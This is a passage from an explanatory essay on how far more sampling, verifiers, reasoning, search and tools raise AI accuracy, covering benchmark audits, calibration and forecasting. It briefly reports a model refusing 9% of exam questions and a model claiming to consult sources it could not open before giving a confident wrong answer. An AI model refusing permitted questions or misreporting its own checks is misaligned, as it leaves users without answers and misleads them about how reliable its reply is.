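Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that unit tests for programs impose a ceiling of this kind. They found that if a wrong program that passes the tests does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten. One reason is that a system that stops at the first accepted program makes its later attempts mostly on hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

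A verifier can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software issues, with a language model judging its fixes. When the agent had only one attempt, filtering out fixes the judge rejected lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The values of T and F also depend on which model wrote the answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar compared the original tests with a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. The stronger model can still have the higher ceiling. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests passed every correct program, the ceilings would be about 88% and 97%.

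*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses different mathematics and also finds that performance eventually reaches a plateau. In its analysis, the shortfall from the best achievable result depends on T − F, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the verifier's verdicts are useless.

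### When more checks help

It seems natural to ask several judges and go with the majority. The ceiling formula shows when this works, if one rewrites it as odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × T/F

Extra checks raise the ceiling only if they raise T/F, the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. Iyengar proves that they lower the ceiling exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

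A majority vote makes the verdict on each answer more likely to match the one most judges would give. If a wrong answer fools 25% of judges, one random judge accepts it 25% of the time, but a majority of nine accepts it only about 5% of the time. If it fools 75% of judges, the majority accepts it about 95% of the time. Adding judges therefore helps reject mistakes that fool only a minority of judges, but makes the vote more likely to accept mistakes that fool most of them.

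Iyengar used eight language models to judge answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On the MATH problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. Going from one check to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. The rate for wrong answers rose slightly more in proportion, and the extra checks barely changed the final success rate.

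On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine checks cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. This added 1.2 percentage points to the success rate with four samples per question and 4.8 points with 64.

Each check also uses computing that could have produced another sample. Iyengar's system divides a fixed amount of computing between samples and checks after a trial on a small set of questions. A version of it came within a percentage point of the best division in every setting, while always using nine checks was never best. But the trial questions need known answers. Without them, nobody can measure p, T or F, so a user whose question has no checkable answer can't calculate how far to trust an accepted answer.

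### Training can change the most common answer

The modal ceiling applies to a fixed model, and further training can raise it, even without an answer key. In one method, the model answers each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match the majority. This seems likely only to make the model more confident in its mistakes.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that training can correct some of a model's wrong majority answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, and tested it on problems it had not been trained on. Its majority answer was originally wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would correct.

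Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that each training step combines the changes from many problems, 256 in this case, and applies them to the same parameters. In the several models they measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the majority answers to different problems are wrong in unrelated ways, their effects mostly cancel out, while the effects of the right answers add up. In the first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but they estimated that the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

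They also flipped some of the true labels. Flipping 30% at random did not change the average direction of the update, but flipping about the same share according to response length turned it by about 97 degrees, so it no longer pointed towards the right answers at all. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail when the same misconception affects many problems. For example, if a model always counted 2100 as a leap year, that error would push the training in the same wrong direction on every weekday problem it affected.

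Training on true answers still improved voting much more than training on majority answers. On all 500 test problems, the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority answers, and to 84.5% after training on true ones. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 and 26 percentage points respectively, so training on the majority mainly taught the model to give in one try an answer that it had previously needed a vote to find. These were short runs with one small model, from a family that is known to improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

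### Thinking longer

Longer reasoning can change a model's most common answer without further training. In the weekday example, a vote among immediate answers would pick whichever day came up slightly more often, but if the model writes out the calculation first, most of its samples may give Sunday.

There is good evidence that a longer chain of thought can improve answers more than voting can. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies problems about whether points in a network are connected, and proves that in some settings one long chain of thought has an exponential advantage over a vote among short ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), voting slightly improved a Gemma 3 model's results on a task with a long series of steps, but far less than reasoning with the same number of tokens did. *L1* (2025), which trained models to control the length of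 their reasoning, also found that voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning for the same number of tokens.

The gains level off, however. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning reasoning on produced one large improvement on multiple-choice questions, followed by a "long shallow plateau" as the token limit rose. One reason was that the models left most of their allowance unused. On a medium setting, they averaged between 590 and 1,611 tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the limit.

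Asking a model to reconsider a finished answer is often a poor use of additional computing. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared this with drawing the same number of separate answers, and found that separate answers did better in both competition mathematics and programming. The main reason seemed to be that models explored less when they could see their earlier answers. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh answer and then repeated almost the same solution as its eighth, when the right answer was 735. The extra length of the prompt was not the cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code made no clear difference. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) likewise found that small models do worse when they criticize and revise their own work than when they are sampled repeatedly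 with the same amount of computing.

Alternating between two models can help. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of building on earlier answers. In 53.8% of runs, the answers got stuck within the first four rounds, so further rounds were unlikely to produce anything different. Alternating between two models reduced this share by 21.2 percentage points. It also raised coverage 3.3 points above that of separate samples using the same amount of computing. The accuracy of the returned answers improved less, by at least 2.2 points for the one method they report.

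### Better verifiers

A better verifier also raises the ceiling. In the earlier example, where the model was right 10% of the time, cutting F from 10% to about 1% would raise the ceiling from 50% to 90%. If F is zero, as it very nearly is for a proof checker, the ceiling is 100% for any question the model sometimes gets right.

Several methods improve verifiers made from language models. *V1* (2026) found that models choose better among their own answers by comparing them in pairs than by scoring each one separately. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a verifier with 1.7 billion parameters that worked about as well as an untrained one with 8 billion. The paper then used a trained verifier's feedback to train the model that writes the answers. On a set of hard problems, that model's first-attempt success rate, before any feedback, rose from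 36.7% to 47.7%.

A verifier that works well on one subject may work poorly on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. Choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, worse than a single judge. Researchers could detect this failure because both benchmarks have answer keys, but someone using the same score on questions without known answers would not notice it.

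### Tasks without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They were discussing whether AI can automate AI research. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify, which most tests of this question use.

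A task can be extremely hard and still be verifiable. For example, a computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An open-ended task, such as finding a promising explanation for a strange experimental result, has no comparable check. Voting among sampled answers is also difficult, since two good explanations may have little in common.

Kapoor and colleagues base their view partly on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents based on frontier models received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

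This is direct evidence that ample computing did not make up for the lack of a verifier, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew the subject unusually well, though they may have favoured their own approach. The tasks were also long and loosely defined, so the missing verifier may not have been the main difficulty. A single round of tests can show a gap, but not that it is growing.

The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks might grow because reinforcement learning works most reliably when a program can mark the answers. Developers can use the same program to train a model and later to choose among its samples, but open-ended tasks get neither benefit. Progress on verifiable tasks may carry over to open-ended ones, as it did between problems in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, but those were all mathematics problems with definite answers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat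 their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is widening.

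## What hard benchmarks show when models get search, code and more time

Researchers can test a model on a benchmark with and without a tool, then use the answer key to count how many more questions it gets right with the tool. How to interpret the difference depends on why the model was wrong without the tool. Search can supply a missing fact and code can finish a long calculation, but neither helps if the question has two meanings or the answer key contains a mistake.

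### Expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) say they built it because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 80% of the questions need an exact answer and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options, so blind guessing would score about 4% at most. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question reached expert review only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, and then had to pass two rounds of that review.

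R&D World (2026) collected the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published for several models in the first half of 2026. The table's last column shows the net share of questions each model missed without tools but got right with them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
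| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |

In every case, tools let the models correctly answer fewer than a fifth of the questions they had missed without tools. Tool-assisted scores have not changed much with newer models. Vellum, a software company, lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

These figures probably understate how much search helps with ordinary questions, because HLE's makers removed many of the questions that search could answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how the company looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search. People then checked each one and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web.

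The scores also don't show which tool helped. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on Mythos Preview's results, "with tools" meant that the model could search the web, fetch pages, run code and use up to three million tokens, with the software condensing the text every 50,000 tokens. This set-up gives a model more facts, more calculation and more room to think all at once. The model might also find the answer key, since people discuss HLE questions online. Anthropic therefore blocked known sources of answers, had another model read every transcript, and counted any answer retrieved from such a source as wrong.

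Models lose some points because they refuse to answer, not because they are uncertain. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions and scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered. On Artificial Analysis' page of independent results, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a version of Fable 5 that passed refused questions to Opus 4.8 scored 55.5%.

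### Mistakes in the answer key

FutureHouse, a research organisation, used an AI agent and independent experts to check HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. If the literature is right, a model that always gave the true answer would score no more than about 70% on these questions.

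HLE's selection process, which removed questions that AI models answered correctly, helps explain why so many of its answer keys are wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the screening models can answer 80% of the other 950. Screening removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the contributor to match the key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of submissions to about 21% of the questions that remain (50 of 240). Expert reviewers can catch some of these, but they may not have time to check very specialised questions.

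A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question and its official answer. Several models also attempted every question eight times, and the team looked closely at cases where the models and the answer key strongly disagreed. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Experts repaired another 1,143 by changing the question, the answer or the written solution. They could not settle the remaining 689, for example because specialists disagreed or the question needed an unusual assumption.

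Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. So correcting the exam raised scores by about as much as tools did in the table above, although the two comparisons used different models.

The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because questions drew attention when the models disagreed with the key, and a wrong answer that the models shared with the key was less likely to be noticed. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but does not remove it. For now, nobody can tell whether a model's answers to the 689 unsettled questions are right. A user who asks a similar question will not be able to tell either, with or without a search engine.

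### Problems that only need working out

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. These problems mostly test computational uncertainty, meaning that the answer follows from known mathematics but someone has to find and carry out the argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4.

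Vellum notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. But Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also scored 87.8%, so that access cannot explain the general level of the scores.

GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 by about ten points on Tier 4 but trails it by about eight on HLE with tools. Besides hard reasoning, HLE requires obscure facts and familiarity with the conventions of a field. Some answers in its key are also wrong, so a model must make the same mistake to get credit. If HLE tested only reasoning, a model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 should score much higher than 57%.

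Further computing does not always improve a score. FrontierCode 2.0 asks whether a model's change to a real open-source program is good enough for the project to accept. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has several effort settings that control how much work it does. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports an average cost of $6.72 per task at the High setting. The best score, 49.1%, came at the next setting up, Xhigh. At Max, the highest setting, the average cost rose to $44.70 and the score was lower than at Xhigh. A small drop could be chance, but the extra money bought no improvement. (GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at medium effort, so the comparison with Fable isn't like for like.)

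Switching to a better model can improve accuracy for less money than raising the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at its Max setting it cost $12.82 per task to get almost the same score that Fable got for $6.72. The highest setting also takes longer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average of 44.1 minutes per task in a broad set of tests, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Fable ranked first on those tests, so Max effort can help, but it is poor value on some tasks.

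The software around a model can matter more than tools or additional compute. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, in software tuned for it, and 62.7% in the standard software that the test's organisers provide for every model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, attributes the whole difference to how the two programs handled the model's memory. Qiao and colleagues similarly found that a model did long sums more accurately once a program stored its intermediate results. Someone who saw only the 62.7% score might have concluded that the model couldn't solve over a third of the puzzles.

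### Facts a model may already hold

In principle, thinking cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Two studies tested how much thinking helps models answer factual questions without tools, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports tests of 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, with varying amounts of thinking time. For most models, thinking longer did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because their smallest token limits cut off the reasoning. On the SimpleQA question set, they gained over six points as the limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and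 nothing more at 2,048.

Longer thinking often increased the number of wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning on SimpleQA increased from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, the share of all questions it answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points. Wrong answers can increase while accuracy stays the same, because a model can also decline to answer. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined when it thought for less time.

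The model's reasoning suggests how this happens. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then wrote about checking the researcher's CV and a list on a website, though it could open neither, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. At high effort, the wrong answer also tended to appear earlier in the reasoning, on average after 17% of the text instead of 46%.

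Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why thinking cannot fill a real gap. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model and R̂ the final reply. If the system can only query the model, however often, then

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The left side is the information that the reply carries about the correct answer, and the right side is the information that the trained model carries about it. Reasoning and repeated sampling only process what is already in the model, so they can't increase it. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers, then

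probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + 1) / log₂ m

with information measured in bits. A birthday has 365 possible dates, which is about 8.5 bits. If the model holds three bits of information about it, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 53%, whatever the amount of thinking. If it holds none, the guaranteed minimum is 88%. The true figure is then 99.7%, since the model can only guess, so the inequality gives a safe limit and not a prediction.

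### How much the models have stored

The second study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), examined how often the gap is real. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question without reasoning first. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage and in both directions, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. They worded each question two ways.

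GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking, and 11% or 12% with it. Thinking helped models designed to reason recall 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not immediately available, but only 5% to 20% of those that did not seem to be stored.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A model counts as having stored a fact if it usually succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it usually gets all four questions right. Suppose the model had an independent 90% chance of succeeding on each task and each question. It would then seem to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%, even though its memory was the same in both tests.

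Other results in the study are harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It immediately recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the passage gave the fact, but not when they could choose from a list of answers, so the same model can get the same fact right or wrong depending on how much the question prompts it.

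Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. It also made the answers more consistent, so the gains did not come just from more varied answers giving the model more chances to hit the right one.

### Why both studies can be right

Calderon and colleagues switched thinking on and off, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared longer thinking with shorter thinking. A model may recall a stored fact after thinking briefly, and thinking ten times as long may add little. Zhao and colleagues say that switching thinking on can still help, but that the benefit levels off afterwards.

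The questions also differed. The Wikipedia study chose its source because developers are likely to include it in training, and the strongest models had stored nearly all of the facts. Thinking recovers more answers when the model has stored more of them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions that a model cannot answer immediately, thinking might recover half of the stored facts and a tenth of the others. It would then recover about 460 answers if the model had stored 900 of them, but only about 140 if the model had stored 100.

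A little more computation may therefore fix an answer that seems to reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. But users can't see which facts the model has stored, and further reasoning about a fact it never learned may leave it confident in a made-up answer.

### What search adds

Zhao and colleagues' inequality no longer applies when a model can search the web, because the system doesn't rely only on what is in the model. They tested this with GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. With a search tool, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy did not change and its share of wrong answers rose by over ten percentage points.

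So the same extra compute helped or hurt depending on whether the model had something new to read. With search, a model given more time can try another query, open another page or compare two sources that disagree.

Stronger models show a similar pattern on BrowseComp, an earlier test of hard-to-find facts on the open web. In scores collected by R&D World, Claude Mythos 5 got 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, which removed 44% of the remaining errors. Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5% with a team. Both teams removed a much larger share of errors than tools did on HLE. Every BrowseComp question has an answer somewhere on the web, whereas HLE's makers tried to exclude such questions.

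People who write questions for tests like BrowseComp start from facts that are on record. They could not ask how many people crossed London Bridge on a particular day in 1650, because they would have no answer to put in the key. A score of 93% on BrowseComp therefore does not mean that search settles 93% of the factual questions people ask.

### Future events

No search can find the outcome of an event that has not happened, so a forecaster has to give a probability. The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

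If the chance of an event is really p, the expected score for a forecast of f is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which disappears when f equals p, leaving only the second term. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days. It rains on about 70 of them, each adding 0.09 to the total, and stays dry on about 30, each adding 0.49, so the average score is 0.21. A forecaster who said 90% on all those days would score 0.25, the same as someone who always said 50%.

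A perfect forecaster scores above zero unless every event is certain in advance. A score of 0.1 could be excellent on close elections but poor on events that are almost certain. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench therefore also put questions to experienced human forecasters, whose scores can be compared with the models' scores.

The two terms also show what search and computing can each do. Search changes p, because the probability of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the best possible forecast for a vote in parliament is 50% for somebody who knows only the size of the parties. Its expected score is 0.25. Now suppose a newspaper has asked the undecided members how they will vote, and anyone who reads it can put the chance at either 90% or 10%. The expected score falls to 0.09. That remainder is irreducible for a forecaster with that newspaper, though perhaps not for a party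 whip who has spoken to every member.

Extra computing can reduce the first term. If a model's forecasts for the same event scatter around the right probability, p, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scatter adds 0.01 to the expected score. Averaging ten independent forecasts cuts this to 0.001. But if the forecasts are always ten percentage points too high, averaging doesn't reduce that error. Even unlimited computing can't take the expected score below p(1 − p) unless it extracts new information from the evidence.

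Testing how well a model forecasts with search is difficult on past events, because the search engine may return an article that reports the outcome and make the model look better at forecasting than it is. Blocking pages by date helps if the dates are right and nobody has updated the pages since. The safer method, which ForecastBench uses, is to ask about future events and score the answers once the outcomes are known.

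### Questions with more than one meaning

Most tests in this field avoid ambiguous questions. Calderon and colleagues checked theirs with web search and dropped a fact if any question about it had several answers or needed clarification. This and other checks left about 2,200 of the 5,000 candidate facts. Excluding ambiguous questions was sensible because they wanted to measure memory, but it means a model could get a perfect score on their test and still misunderstand its users.

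Some HLE questions are unintentionally ambiguous. The faults that Zhai and colleagues list include questions that allow several interpretations or omit a necessary condition. A model that responded to such a question by asking for clarification would get no credit, because the exam accepts only a final answer.

Search cannot resolve uncertainty about what a user means. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask when the first Harry Potter film came out want the date of its British release, and 40% want the date of its London premiere, twelve days earlier. A search will find both dates, but the model still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which one this user wants. If it gives only the release date, it will satisfy 60% of users, no matter how many pages it reads.

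Here the model can give both dates, which works when the possible meanings are few and the answers are short. But an agent told to "delete the old files" can't carry out two readings of the instruction and let the user choose afterwards. The folder may contain clues, such as a note about which files to keep, so it is worth checking first. If the clues aren't enough, only the user can supply the missing information.

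A test of whether models request clarification at the right time would need to include ambiguous questions, hide the intended meaning from the model, let it question a real or simulated user, and grade the final answer against that meaning. It would also need plenty of clear questions, with a penalty for requesting clarification on those. Otherwise a model could get full marks by requesting clarification every time.

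### Uncertainty that comes from the tool

A tool's output can be wrong or uncertain, and the model's reply may not show this. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, work out how to add the tool's uncertainty to the model's. In one of their test questions, Sarah is looking for one species of iris, Emma prefers another, and they find a flower whose measurements are given. The model has to send the measurements to a classifier, a program that identifies the species, and use the result to answer.

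Call the question x, the model's request to the tool a, the tool's output z and the final answer y. The total uncertainty about the answer is

H(y|x) = H(y|z,x) + [H(z|a) − H(z|y,a)] + [H(a|x) − H(a|x,y)]

Here H(y|z,x) is how much the answer varies once the model has read the tool's output, H(z|a) is the uncertainty in the tool's output for a given request, and H(a|x) is the uncertainty about what the model will send to the tool. The subtraction in each pair of brackets removes variation in the tool's output or the request that doesn't affect the answer. For example, if the model ignores the classifier and answers from memory, H(z|y,a) equals H(z|a) and the two cancel.

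The subtracted terms are very hard to calculate, because they require adding up probabilities over an enormous number of possible texts. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose an approximation for cases where the answer depends almost entirely on the tool and the question makes clear what to send:

H(y|x) ≈ H(y|z,x) + H(z|a)

Suppose the classifier gives a 90% probability to one species and 10% to another, and the model always answers correctly for whichever species it receives. The first term is zero and the second is about 0.47 bits, so the answer carries 0.47 bits of uncertainty, all of it from the classifier. Without the classifier, a model choosing evenly among three species would have about 1.58 bits, so the tool removes most of the uncertainty.

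A user could easily miss the remaining uncertainty. If the classifier reports only the more likely species, the model will give the same answer on every try, so a user who samples it repeatedly to judge its confidence would find perfect agreement and no sign of the 10% chance of a different species.

The approximation can also miss uncertainty that comes from the model's request to the tool. Suppose the model mixes up the petal and sepal measurements on one try in five, and the classifier then confidently names the wrong species. Both terms of the approximation are zero, even though the answer varies between tries. The full formula gives about 0.72 bits, all of it from the request. Leaving out the request did little harm in Lymperopoulos and Sarathy's experiments because the tools were simple to call. An agent that has to write a database query or choose search terms has many more ways to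 make a mistake.

Entropy can also be measured in a system that looks up documents before it answers. The look-up program gives each document a probability of being relevant. If one document clearly fits the question, it gets nearly all the probability and the entropy is low. If none fits, the probability spreads roughly evenly over the whole collection and the entropy is high, about 10 bits for 1,000 documents. High entropy can therefore be a sign that the collection doesn't contain the answer.

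All this assumes that the tool reports reasonably accurate probabilities. Commercial search engines don't report any. A tool with low entropy can still be wrong. A drug interaction database that nobody has updated for five years will return the same result every time, even for a pair of drugs whose interaction doctors discovered last year.

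## Can models tell which of their answers are wrong?

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. A pharmacist who reads "I'm not sure about this interaction" will look the drugs up, and a model that could identify its own doubtful answers could check them before replying. This only helps if the answers the model doubts are the ones likely to be wrong. A model may reliably estimate that a quarter of its answers are wrong without being able to identify them.

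### Calibration and discrimination

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish calibration from discrimination using the example of a model that answers every question with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But it has no discrimination because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a user can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

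The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives two right answers with 90% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones with 70% and 30%. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.75. A model that always gives 60% confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the score expected by chance.

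A model's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones well but be poorly calibrated. If a model gave 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, even though 98% is far too high for answers that are all wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families.

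Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with a set of questions and known answers could discover that the answers a model gives with "98%" confidence are wrong and relabel that figure, but relabelling can't help if the model reports the same confidence for every answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC partly because the confidence that models report is often on the wrong scale.

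### What it costs to stay silent

Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved at answering factual questions without tools mostly because they know more facts, and much less because they are better at recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that this ability is inherently difficult to improve.

AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on realistic factual questions. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the samples spread across the groups. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies, which contain many obscure facts.

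Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show how many right answers a model with such figures must withhold to avoid errors. They drew the confidence of right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, which gave an AUROC of 0.71, and then corrected the scores until calibration was almost perfect. Any remaining loss of right answers therefore came from the overlap. The simulated model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold far enough to cut errors from 25% to 5% also discards 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or more.

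The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. At the higher threshold, it gives 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones and declines the other 590, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. With the same two distributions, cutting errors to 5% of the answers given would discard roughly 97% of the right answers.

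AUROC alone does not determine how many right answers a model must give up to reduce its errors. Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers have zero confidence, and the other half have the same spread of confidence as its right answers. Its AUROC is 0.75, better than in the simulation. Dropping the zero-confidence answers halves the error rate to 12.5% without losing any right answers. After that, the model can only drop right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so it must drop 60% of its right answers to reach 5%. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of right answers against errors, because a single AUROC figure does not show such differences.

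### Newer measurements

Most of those AUROC figures come from models that are now obsolete. The 2026 results are patchy, but none comes near 0.95.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after they answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.500 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. The gain was modest for factual recall, perhaps because attempting a mathematics problem can expose a difficulty, while recalling a date gives little sign of whether the memory is reliable. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested methods that estimate confidence from a model's reasoning in high-stakes subjects. One of the stronger methods reached an AUROC of only 0.651, and the method that best separated right answers from wrong ones was not the best calibrated.

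*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than random guessing with calibrated confidence. This is possible because the Brier score penalizes overconfidence heavily. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% confidence scores 0.30, while random guessing on four-option questions with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.19.

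Two of the models beat the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so these results do not show how well the best models can identify their own errors.

### Fewer guesses

Developers can choose how readily a model answers, however well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong, while its accuracy was only two percentage points lower.

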